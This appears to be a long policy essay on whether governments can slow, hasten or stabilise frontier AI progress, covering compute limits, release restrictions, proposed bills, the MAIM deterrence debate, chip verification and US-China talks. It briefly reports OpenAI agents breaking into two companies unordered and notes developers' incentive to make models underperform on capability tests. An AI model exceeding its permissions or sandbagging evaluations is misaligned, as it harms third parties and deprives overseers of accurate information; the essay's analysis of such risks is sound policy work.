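The effect of a limit probably lies between the estimates in the columns, and AI's growing role in research makes it harder to say where. Whitfill and colleagues' model rules out a runaway feedback loop in which AI systems that do research improve their successors without more chips. If such a loop is possible, even the left-hand column could overstate the effect.

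A limit on building data centres would also take time to affect training. Companies use many of their chips to serve customers, and could move some of them to training. A company that used a fifth of its chips for training could quadruple its training compute by using four fifths instead, which would make up for a year without new chips at the assumed growth rate. A cap on training runs would avoid this problem, but companies could still stockpile chips to use when it ends.

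### Money, electricity and immigration

Governments can also speed up AI development. In 2022 Congress set aside $39 billion to subsidise chip factories in the United States, but America's biggest technology companies spend several times as much in a single year on data centres and other equipment. They can already afford nearly every advanced chip the world's factories can produce, so another subsidy would mostly change who pays, unless it funded something they couldn't buy. State money could raise investment more in China, where AI companies earn much less, but export controls limit what those companies can buy with it.

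Electricity is a more promising target, because faster permits could shorten the wait for a grid connection. If faster permits let every American data centre open six months earlier, then with compute doubling every nine months, the country would have about 1.6 times as much compute at any given date as it would have had otherwise. This would be a one-time gain, after which compute would grow at the old rate unless the permits also removed a limit on how much companies could build each year.

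Extra electricity also does little for a country that lacks chips. China builds power stations much faster than the United States, yet Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's large data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's biggest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Immigration rules can speed up or slow down AI research. MacroPolo, a think tank, found that in 2022 about as many of the leading AI researchers at American institutions had earned their undergraduate degrees in China as in the United States. A ban on admitting new Chinese researchers could therefore slow American research considerably and speed up China's. More open rules would help the United States, but the benefit would probably shrink each year, because AI now does more of the research and additional people have to share the same chips.

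### Restrictions on release

In the summer of 2026, the US government restricted several frontier models without passing any new law. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls, Nolan reports. OpenAI then had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and divide access into tiers, because officials decided its capabilities were like those that had led to the restrictions on Anthropic. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* cites the limits on foreign access to Anthropic's models as a sign that export controls now extend from hardware to AI systems themselves.

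The restrictions clearly delayed access, but there is little sign that they slowed development. The break-in at Hugging Face revealed in July that OpenAI was already running a more capable research model, which it did not intend to release, while GPT-5.6 was still new. METR's estimate of the pace in November shows no slowdown either, though it would hardly show a delay of a few weeks. OpenAI did stop training that summer, but by its own decision, to improve its safeguards after the break-in.

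A longer suspension might have slowed development too. Anthropic could not sell the suspended models, and months without that revenue would have left it with less to spend on chips. But the suspension also let it use chips for research that it would otherwise have needed to serve customers. American export law can also treat giving a foreign employee access to controlled technology as an export. If officials had enforced this rule strictly at the laboratories, many researchers could have lost access to the models they were working on, which would have slowed development directly.

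Release restrictions can also hide the pace from outsiders. If the government holds back each model for longer while training continues, a laboratory's best system gets further ahead of anything the public or foreign governments have seen. People who want safer products may accept this gap, but those worried about an intelligence recursion will not, because it would happen inside the laboratory.

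### The proposals before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three major proposals from members of Congress to regulate frontier AI. None had become law by early December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act does not contain binding federal safety standards, so its effect on the pace of development would depend mostly on how often the regulator blocked a model. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. If companies responded as they did in the summer, the requirement would delay access more than development. But a company that expected to wait a year for approval might hesitate to spend billions of dollars on a training run, so a slow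 regulator could reduce the pace even if it never refused a model.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, is the only one of the three that would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It would also put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would double five times during that delay, which would take the 27-hour horizon METR measured in November past 800 hours.

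Limiting growth also requires measuring it. METR's horizon estimates could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a rule that banned models above a certain horizon would be hard to apply fairly. A rule about the rate of growth would be more practical, because errors that affect every model equally cancel out. Even then, one new model is much weaker evidence of a company's pace than a trend over several years, and developers would have a reason to make their models do badly on the test.

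### What a waiting period would do

Amodei proposes a simpler rule, under which a company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Its effect is easy to calculate in an idealised case. Suppose that a laboratory produces a new generation every six months and that time horizons double every 3.6 months. Each generation then brings 6/3.6, or about 1.67, doublings. If the law added a wait of three months, and nothing improved in that time, the cycle would take nine months and the effective doubling time would be

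9 / 1.67 ≈ 5.4 months.

Time horizons would grow a little under fivefold in a year instead of tenfold. On the same assumptions, the 14-day wait Anthropic has adopted would raise the doubling time only to about 3.9 months.

The proviso that nothing improves during the wait is very unlikely to hold. The company's researchers would still come to work, and they could use the older models. Let f be the speed of research during the wait as a share of its usual speed. With a doubling time of D, a cycle of T months and a wait of w months, the new doubling time is

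D × (T + w) / (T + f × w).

If f is zero, the doubling time is 5.4 months, as before. If each new model makes research twice as fast as the previous one did, f is a half and the doubling time is 4.3 months. If each new model makes research only 25% faster, f is 0.8 and the doubling time is less than 3.9 months, so a three-month wait would achieve very little.

METR estimated that AI assistance as a whole makes Anthropic's progress 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast. The newest generation can account for only part of that speedup, so f is probably well above a half today. But f would fall if AI systems did most of the research and each generation was much better at it than the last. A waiting period would therefore slow development more in the circumstances that worry Amodei most, provided that inspectors could tell whether a company was secretly using its new model.

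Companies could also adapt to the rule. Making a larger advance every twelve months instead of a smaller one every six would halve the number of waits. Even if nothing improved during the waits, the doubling time would then be 4.5 months instead of 5.4. A company might also release many small improvements, none of which counted as a much more capable model. A regulator could add these up, but only if it saw every version that the company used internally.

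### Two precedents

Governments have changed the pace of other technologies, and the covid vaccines are the best-known case of speeding one up. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and American regulators authorised the first vaccine that December. The previous record for a new vaccine was about four years. Under Operation Warp Speed, which began in May 2020, the US government ordered hundreds of millions of doses in advance and paid companies to prepare for mass production while they were still testing their vaccines, instead of afterwards as usual.

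The government deserves only part of the credit. Pfizer and BioNTech, which made the first vaccine authorised in the United States, had started before the programme existed and accepted an advance order but no American money for development. The technique behind their vaccine had taken decades to develop. Still, public money plausibly saved a good deal of time in manufacturing, because it covered a financial risk that companies would not otherwise have taken so early. Frontier AI companies already take enormous risks with private money, so the same approach would probably speed them up less.

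There is unusually good evidence that the US government slowed research on embryonic stem cells. In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding to work on cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still use private money, and the restriction did not apply to other countries. In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) used citations between papers to estimate how much research Americans would have produced without the restriction. American output fell 35 to 40% short of that baseline. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003. The field then recovered, largely because of scientists at elite universities and those who worked with partners abroad.

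The restriction on stem-cell research worked for about two years, until researchers found other funding and other places to work. Chinese laboratories have similarly worked around the chip controls by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and buying from Huawei. A two-year delay was modest for stem-cell research, but in AI it is longer than any of the estimates above of the American lead.

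## Whether threats or agreements between rivals can hold the pace

A government can slow its own laboratories only until its rivals catch up, so a longer slowdown has to bind them too. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope to achieve this through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which each state expects its rivals to disable any project aimed at dominance. Others want rival governments to sign an agreement and verify that each side keeps it. Critics began attacking MAIM within weeks of publication, and Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in September 2025.

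### What rivals can see

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that neither country could follow the other's progress well enough to know when to act. Spies and satellites can track chips and data centres, but progress also comes from better methods, which satellites cannot photograph. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its cheaply trained R1 model in January 2025, it surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations. Frontier research is also spread over at least a dozen American laboratories, and one of them might complete a sudden advance before foreign intelligence confirmed it was under way.

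Governments could misjudge a rival's AI work. Washington might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence and sabotage the project. It might also miss an important new design and do nothing. Arnold fears that uncertainty would push both countries to strike early, since each would know the other was weighing the same choice.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. That is correct, but it doesn't dispose of the objection, because a false alarm does more harm when a government has a standing policy of acting on alarms. False alarms would also be common even with good intelligence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 5% chance at any given time that a rival has begun an intelligence recursion. Intelligence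 services detect 90% of real recursions, and wrongly report one 10% of the time when there is none. The chance that an alarm is right is then

(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 0.32.

About two in three alarms would be false. The services would have to cut their rate of false reports from 10% to about 0.5% for nine in ten alarms to be right. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that inspections will provide better information, so their answer to Arnold depends on access that neither government has yet granted.

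China might also be able to monitor American AI projects more easily than the United States can monitor Chinese ones. Arnold thinks so because American laboratories guard their secrets badly and Chinese laboratories have close ties to their government. However, Chinese companies publish many of their models, which helps the Americans. A threat of sabotage restrains a project only if rivals can find the project, so MAIM might restrain American laboratories more than Chinese ones.

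### Where to draw the line

David Abecassis of MIRI tests MAIM against a list of conditions for successful deterrence. Rivals must be able to detect the forbidden act, and the result they fear must be impossible to reach without it. He thinks a ban on intelligence recursion meets neither condition well. Laboratories automate their research gradually, and no single step would obviously justify an attack. Developers can't predict how good their own next model will be at finding software flaws, so a foreign government is unlikely to. If rivals wait until research is fully automated, they may have very little time left to act.

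Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, on most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which gives rivals time to disrupt it. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have not specified how destructive the attack would have to be, but rivals still seem unwilling to test the threshold.

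Vague threats can deter, but a government may not notice the gradual automation of AI research as readily as it would a power outage. Suppose AI systems did 95% of a laboratory's work and a few employees approved each plan. This would not count as a recursion, because people still supervised the research, but a rival would have most of the same reasons to fear it. Governments could agree on a stricter definition, but to apply it they would need to know how the laboratory divided its work between people and machines.

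Abecassis also finds the argument circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept inspections, but without inspections a government may not know when to carry out the threat. The government could instead threaten any country that refused to admit inspectors, since a refusal is easy to see. But this would mean threatening data centres that might be harmless, or targets unrelated to AI, and Abecassis expects states to resist such blackmail.

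Hendrycks and Khoja think deterrence can rely on each state's own spies at first and on international verification later. This could break the circle, at least for projects large enough for spies to find. But governments would have to rely on threats most heavily at the beginning, when their information was worst.

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that states might need earlier lines with wider safety margins if recursion proved too late a trigger. An earlier line would solve much of the monitoring problem, but it would slow ordinary AI development as well as the dangerous kind, and MAIM would start to resemble an enforced version of the halt that MIRI wants.

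### Whether a threat would stop anyone

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND doubt that even a believable threat would work. A state that gives in loses its AI project, which is the most it can lose by ignoring the threat, so it may as well continue.

This is slightly too strong, because a state that continues also risks wasting the money it spends. Let V be the value of success, K the remaining cost of the project, and s the chance that rivals stop it. If sabotage is the only obstacle and brings no further punishment, continuing is worthwhile when

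(1 − s) × V > K, or s < 1 − K/V.

If success is worth ten times the cost, the state should give up only if it expects sabotage to succeed more than 90% of the time. If success is worth a hundred times the cost, the threshold rises to 99%. Hendrycks and colleagues think superintelligence might let one state dominate all the others, which would make the value of success enormous. A larger prize gives rivals more reason to sabotage the project, but it also means their sabotage must be more reliable to deter the state from pursuing it.

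Sabotage is unlikely to be very reliable. Abecassis points out that developers could resume from a saved copy of their model. In the tabletop exercises he describes, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other covertly, and both kept developing AI, but more slowly, though he admits the sample is limited. Mazarr adds in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A state could threaten wider punishment instead, but Abecassis thinks this would carry a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation.

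Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the cost of protection would slow even a determined state. Fortifying its data centres and refusing to negotiate would also show its rivals how hostile it was. They also doubt that any state would continue, whatever the consequences, in the face of its rivals' response.

Their reply supports a slower race better than it supports a stalemate. If a project loses two months of progress in every six to sabotage, it moves at two thirds of its former pace, and a time horizon that had been doubling every 3.6 months doubles every 5.4 months. In the ideal case, a compulsory three-month wait between generations would have the same effect without the risk of war.

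The RAND researchers worry more that a state might strike too soon. They expect a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side watches the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia". Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. But they think the race creates this danger, and that MAIM reduces it by giving states smaller steps to take first and a way to discuss their limits.

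Whether they are right depends on what governments would do otherwise. If Beijing already planned to attack an American recursion, agreed limits and warnings would make the attack less likely to start a war. But Mazarr says most reports suggest that Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and do not expect a moment of profound strategic disadvantage. If so, persuading Beijing to treat a rival's research as an act of war could create much of the danger that MAIM is meant to manage.

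### Why AI is unlike nuclear weapons

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven features that made nuclear deterrence effective. For example, a nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the victim can see it coming and tell who launched it. The victim's weapons will very probably survive and succeed in retaliation. AI development has no comparable moment of attack, an AI attack may be hard to trace, and nobody knows whether a damaged country could respond in kind.

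Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong standard for a strategy of prevention rather than retaliation. They are right, which greatly weakens the objections about tracing attacks and surviving a first strike.

Wildeford and Delaney also object that a threat of sabotage can itself be deterred, and this objection is harder to answer. In 2018 the United States said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. Chinese leaders might therefore risk American superintelligence rather than attack an American AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same American warning to show that vague threats work. But if the warning works, it may also deter the attacks on which MAIM relies. Washington could promise not to retaliate for sabotage of its data centres, but it is hard to imagine a president doing so.

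### Slower, hidden or faster

A threat would affect the pace differently depending on when a government expected its rivals to find the project. If it expected them to find and disable a recursion almost as soon as it began, it would have good reason not to start. If it thought it could keep going for a while, it would have a reason to hurry. Suppose a project faces a 10% chance of successful sabotage each month. The chance that it survives for twelve months is

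0.9¹² ≈ 28%,

while a version that takes only six months has a 53% chance. The RAND researchers identify a further reason to hurry: a state that reached superintelligence before its rivals struck could use it to block their attack. A partly effective threat might therefore delay the start of a recursion and then make it faster.

A threat could also drive development into hiding. Building protected sites and dividing research among them takes time and money, so the move would slow a project at first. But a government that loses sight of its rival's work may assume the worst and speed up its own. The secrecy would also make a later agreement harder to check.

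Some of MAIM's critics want more protection for AI. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring conflict by making the American AI industry resilient enough to survive disruption. Mazarr suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI, and that the United States also gather better intelligence, keep investing in AI, and protect its infrastructure, partly by hiding and dispersing it. He argues that the Cold War never became a direct war because neither side could gain by striking first, and that MAIM reverses this logic by relying on preventive attacks to keep the peace.

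Mazarr's strategy might make war less likely, but it would not bind anyone to a pace of AI development. Under it, the United States would also conceal its own AI infrastructure while learning as much as possible about China's. If China did the same, both could end up knowing less about each other's. Mazarr worries less than MAIM's proponents about a sudden shift in power because he expects superintelligence to emerge in many small, uneven steps. METR's finding that AI is improving faster on tasks with checkable answers fits his prediction of unevenness, but his prediction of gradual change is less secure now that time horizons are growing about tenfold a year.

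### What inspectors would need to check

How hard an agreement is to check depends on what it forbids. Under a halt, inspectors would mainly need to find the advanced chips and make sure nobody was using large numbers of them for training. A cap on training runs would require them to measure each run. A waiting period or a ban on recursion would be harder to check, because it restricts what a company does inside its own laboratory with models it already has.

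| What inspectors need to know | Possible methods | How mature they are |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips exist | Factory and customs records, a shared register | Usable now, but smuggling leaves large gaps |
| Where the chips are | Satellite images, electricity use, site visits, signals from the chips | Usable for large sites; less tested for single chips |
| What the chips are computing | Sampled records, monitoring devices | Mostly designs and early prototypes |
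| Whether people direct the research | Interviews, whistleblowers, resident inspectors | A few voluntary arrangements |

Verification is easiest to start with chips because only a few factories make the best ones, but chips are much harder to count after they leave the factory. Epoch AI's estimate of chip smuggling into China is uncertain enough to allow for more than a million H100-equivalents that an inspector could neither find nor rule out.

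Less than 1% of that uncertainty could hide a useful project. Running for a year at 40% of their top speed, 10,000 H100s could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly six times Epoch AI's estimate for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. That is far short of what a new frontier model would need, but the same chips could run many copies of a stolen one. Better methods would also let the hidden chips do more over time. If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, then after two years 10,000 chips could do what now takes 80,000. Negotiators would have to keep lowering a limit on compute to prevent capability from rising.

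A chip can help prove where it is by replying to a coded message from a server at a known location. A signal travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within five milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. The owner could delay the reply to make the chip seem more distant, but could not make the signal travel faster. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key and answers from another machine. It also does not show what the chip is doing.

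For that, Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that chips occasionally save a record of the weights of the model they are training. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to show that the saved records came from a permitted training run. If a share v of the chips held evidence of a forbidden run and inspectors checked n of them, the chance of finding at least one would be

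1 − (1 − v)ⁿ.

If 1% of the chips in a data centre were used to break an agreement, checking 300 at random would give about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. Inspectors could therefore police an enormous data centre by examining a tiny part of it. But the records of what the chips were used for must be very hard to forge, and inspectors cannot sample chips they don't know about.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) found in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that states could eventually combine six largely independent ways to verify an agreement. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three rely on people, for instance through whistleblower programmes. A state trying to cheat would have to defeat several at once. But many of the technologies did not yet exist or had not been seriously tested against attempts to break them.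 Hendrycks and Khoja call the early work on verification promising but think states will not hurry to adopt it without a strong reason.

Checking whether people still direct a laboratory's research may be the hardest problem. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR could give only a wide range for how much AI was speeding up the company's progress. Chinese inspectors in California would probably see less than METR did. Inspectors could therefore enforce a simple halt much sooner than a ban on recursion, even though MAIM depends most on detecting recursion.

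### Transparency and security

Better technology would not remove every obstacle to an agreement. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states so often pay for arms races that they could avoid by negotiating. Their answer is that a state must reveal enough about its weapons to prove that it is complying, but what it reveals may also help its enemies attack it. Let m be the least transparency that would satisfy the rival, and x the most that a state can allow without endangering itself. An agreement is possible only if

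m ≤ x

for both sides. Where it is not, the two may go on arming even though both would prefer a deal.

Coe and Vaynman find evidence for this in the arms races between the world wars, in the Cold War and in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had secretly destroyed most of its banned weapons, but it still obstructed the inspectors sent to confirm this. Saddam Hussein had reason to fear what they might learn about his security forces, and when the United States and Britain bombed Iraq in 1998, American planners drew partly on information from the inspections. A state can therefore have good reasons to obstruct inspections even when it is not hiding banned weapons.

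The problem may be worse for AI. An inspector can examine a missile without acquiring one, but an inspector who copies a model's weights has the model, and one who learns how a laboratory trained it can pass on the method. Arnold similarly argues that a spy sent to judge a rival's progress could also steal its research. Counting chips reveals much less, although a rival could use a list of data centres to choose targets. An agreement about chips should therefore be easier to reach than one about research.

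Monitoring devices that report only whether a site is complying would let a government give stronger proof of compliance while revealing less about the site. But each country would have to trust that the device in its own data centre wasn't collecting secrets and that the one in its rival's data centre was reporting accurately. The two could build the devices jointly and take some apart at random to check them, though this would take time to arrange. Plan A proposes making developers publish their training methods, so that inspectors have fewer secrets to steal. This would mostly disadvantage the leading country, which would give up much of its lead.

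### Talks between Washington and Beijing

In an essay of September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei called for cooperation with China on the pace of AI and for continued restrictions on the chips China could buy. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that two days later Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry, said all parties should work together on AI, and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance. The state-run newspaper Global Times had already called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI.

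Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports the technology commentator Xiang Ligang's objection that Amodei wanted China's help with a slowdown while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

These objections concerned the terms and the motive, and they leave open whether Beijing would accept an equal limit. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like if Washington also denied China the compute to work at the frontier. Amodei's plan does not adequately address this problem, since it depends on the American lead lasting. An agreement that slowed both countries equally would still favour the United States, because it would preserve the gap between them. China might want more chips in return, and Washington would see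 that as giving up part of its lead.

Xi Jinping visited the White House on September 24. The next day, the White House announced a regular "super intelligence" dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about serious incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The dialogue's next meeting was due by November. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the dialogue is not specifically about AI vastly better than humans. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese State Council called the same body the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

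Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said the dialogue with China could not be allowed to "drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Trump said at the time of the summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). China called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, which does not suggest that it was preparing to slow down (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026).

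Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen around the Asia-Pacific summit of November 18 and 19. On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the meeting would take the dialogue further. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control. He did not commit to slowing AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

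On the eve of the summit, the two governments had not made public who would staff the incident channel or how they would respond to an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Nor had they announced any limit on training, any inspections or any understanding about sabotage. These statements cover what the two sides planned for Shenzhen and are not evidence of what the meeting achieved. Washington's new limits on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies took effect on the second day of the summit, which made Lee's question a practical one.

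An incident channel could still prevent a disaster. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into two other companies without anyone ordering it. If they had broken into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might have thought it was an American attack, and a prompt warning could have helped convince them otherwise. But such a channel does not limit what either side builds. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and did not sign their first treaty limiting missiles until 1972.

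Exchanging testing methods may matter more for the pace, because the less worried government tends to determine whether both countries race. If American and Chinese officials ran the same tests and saw the same dangerous behaviour, they might agree about the risk, though each would still need a way to check that the other was holding back.

### Whether threats help agreements

Hendrycks and Khoja present deterrence as a route to agreement. A threat gives a reluctant state a reason to accept inspections, and it gives both states a way to respond to violations. Delaney also thinks that states deterring one another would want reliable verification, because without it each would be tempted to break out before the other did. Threats could even ease the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe, because a government that already accepts that its rivals can disable its data centres loses less by revealing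 where those centres are.

The same threat could easily make a government less willing to accept inspections. If it expects an attack soon, it has a strong reason to hide its best data centre, even if the work there is permitted. Dispersing and concealing AI infrastructure, as Mazarr proposes, would protect it from sabotage but make an agreement about chips much harder to verify.

An agreement would also need more open enforcement than the covert sabotage that makes MAIM plausible without one. A threat alone may work even if the victim cannot identify the saboteur, but an agreement also has to assure each government that complying will protect it. If a Chinese data centre fails for no clear reason while China is complying, Beijing may suspect the United States and conclude that compliance is worthless. If China is cheating, Beijing cannot tell from an unexplained failure which activity it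 has to stop.

The two approaches fit together best if each government threatens only sites that refuse inspection or break an agreed rule, and promises not to attack any others. This would combine Hendrycks and Khoja's threats with a narrower version of Mazarr's promise not to attack. Each side would have to give up covert attacks on permitted projects, including attacks it might get away with. Both would also need inspectors who could tell a permitted project from a forbidden one, but methods for seeing what a chip is computing are still among the least developed verification tools.

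## Whether steady growth counts as acceleration

Two governments that promised to let AI grow steadily would first have to agree on what "steadily" means. It could mean that capability doubles at regular intervals, that it rises by the same amount every month, or that it grows no faster than the safeguards meant to control it. Growth that is steady in one of these senses can be unsteady in another, and it may still be faster than it would have been otherwise.

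### How the meanings diverge

Kinniment and colleagues measured a 27-hour time horizon in November 2026. If it keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about 100-fold in two years, to some 2,700 hours, or roughly 16 months of one person's full-time work.

The first doubling adds 27 hours to the horizon. If every later period of 3.6 months also added 27 hours, instead of doubling the horizon again, it would reach about 207 hours after two years, or a little over five weeks of work. The next doubling would then take more than two years.

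If AI grows only as fast as safeguards allow, its growth has no fixed rate. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers need six months to find and fix the new faults that come with each doubling. AI could then double four times in two years, to about 430 hours. If researchers found a fault they couldn't fix, growth would have to stop. If AI greatly sped up safety research, growth could be faster than it is today and still count as steady.

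Amodei has something like this in mind when he calls for a "balanced rate" of development, slow enough that "risk prevention has time to keep up". This meaning matters most for safety but is the hardest to write into a treaty, because nobody has a unit for safeguards comparable to the time horizon for capabilities. It also overlooks that safeguards already far behind capabilities will stay far behind if both improve at the same speed.

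A constant rate is easier to define, but whether growth is constant depends on the measure. Fithian found that some doublings of the time horizon are easier than others, so a horizon that doubled at regular intervals could still reflect uneven progress. Naam points out that the length of real tasks OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's chart would suggest. A company could exceed a speed limit on one of these measures while staying well within it on the other.

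### What it takes to hold a pace

Keeping capability growing at a constant rate may require more and more research. Cotra works out what it took to double the pace of progress at Anthropic. Better methods are only one source of progress, so if the whole speedup came from them, they must have improved two to three times as fast as before. If labour and compute matter equally in finding better methods, labour has to increase four- to ninefold, the square of that figure.

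Each improvement is also harder to find than the last, and faster progress uses up the easy ones sooner. Cotra therefore guesses that AI now multiplies research labour at Anthropic by about ten, while the company's staff informally estimate about twelve. The squaring depends heavily on assuming that labour and compute matter equally, and Cotra calls the result very uncertain.

If the reasoning is right, Anthropic can't hold its present pace at its present level of automation unless compute starts to grow faster. Its human workforce grows no faster than it used to, so AI has to contribute more each year to keep the doubling time constant. This is a problem for the stabilising strategy, which permits only human-directed research. Laboratories that wanted to keep up a 3.6-month doubling would have to give AI more and more of the work, which would bring them closer to the limit their rivals had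 threatened to enforce. They might have to accept slower growth to keep people firmly in charge.

### One pace against four baselines

Whether a steady pace is fast or slow depends on the baseline. The table compares four courses over about two years. The figures are illustrative, not a forecast. METR reported the seven-month trend in March 2025, in the paper now titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.

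| Course of events | Time per doubling | Growth of the time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | No doublings | None |
| METR's trend as of March 2025 | 7 months | About 11 times |
| Steady growth at the recent rate | 3.6 months | About 100 times |
| Intelligence recursion | 3.6 months, then a tenth less each time | About 1,000 times |

For the recursion, the time needed for n doublings is

36 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months,

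so ten doublings take about 23 months. However large n becomes, the total never reaches 36 months, which means that the time horizon would become infinite within three years. No real process does this. At some point chips or ideas would run short, though METR saw no such bottleneck at Anthropic, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes (RSI is recursive self-improvement).

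Suppose a policy held the doubling time at exactly 3.6 months. The time horizon would reach 100 times its present length in 24 months, compared with 18 months with a recursion and 47 months on the older trend. The policy would therefore delay that level of AI by six months relative to the recursion but bring it forward by almost two years relative to the older trend, and if the baseline is a halt, all of the growth counts as acceleration.

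The historical baseline also depends on where one starts counting, so someone could make today's pace look normal by starting late. With its first set of tasks, METR found a doubling time of 196 days over the whole period but 165 days from 2023 onward. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Over two years, a doubling time of 210 days produces 11-fold growth, while 135 days produces 42-fold growth.

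Forecasts of the baseline have not been reliable. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's January 2026 update, predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once companies finished shifting much of their compute into reinforcement learning. By November, growth had not slowed. At the current rate, AI would become able to do tasks that take a person a month (167 hours) in around September 2027. METR's researchers originally expected this between mid-2028 and mid-2030 if the long-run trend continued, or possibly in early 2027 if the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 continued.

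### The net effect of the stabilising strategy

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang combine a threat that would remove the fastest path with measures at home that add inputs, such as chip factories, immigration and wider adoption. The net effect depends on how likely a recursion was in the first place, how reliably threats would prevent it, and how much the measures at home speed up ordinary progress. As a rough sum, the expected delay is

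q × h × G − A

where q is the chance of a recursion without the strategy, h the chance that deterrence would prevent it, G the months by which a recursion would bring forward some level of AI, and A the months by which the other measures do.

Suppose q and h are both a half. In the example above, a recursion would bring a 100-fold longer time horizon forward by about six months, so deterrence causes an expected delay of only a month and a half. The measures at home would cancel that delay if they made ordinary progress about 6% faster. A recursion would bring a 10,000-fold longer horizon forward by almost 21 months, so the expected delay is about five months, and ordinary progress would have to be 12% faster to cancel it. The strategy is therefore more likely to delay very advanced AI than the systems of the next year or two.

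Timing also supports this conclusion. New chip factories take years to build, so they would add little to progress at first, while a threat could affect a laboratory's plans as soon as its government believed the threat. But if deterrence failed, a recursion could still use the factories' chips.

Ordinary progress could also speed up without breaking any of the proposed rules. If a country cut the doubling time of its AI systems' time horizons to three months while keeping people in charge of research, those horizons would grow 256-fold in two years instead of 100-fold. "Stabilise" is a fair word for removing the most extreme outcome, which makes the pace more predictable, but the most likely pace could still go up.

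### The same danger, later

Critics can object that steady growth eventually produces equally capable AI. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows 1,000-fold in three years, compared with just under two years with the recursion in the example. If AI that capable is uncontrollable, the strategy has postponed the disaster by about a year.

They can also object that calling growth "steady" makes a race seem acceptable. A government that has accepted continued growth as the safe course can describe every new data centre as keeping up, and its rival can do the same. Delaney notes that the United States might use "salami-slicing tactics", raising its computing capacity and the size of its training runs so gradually that China never sees a clear moment to interfere. Delaney gives this as a reason to doubt that deterrence would work, but it would also give a government determined to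 win good reason to favour steady growth.

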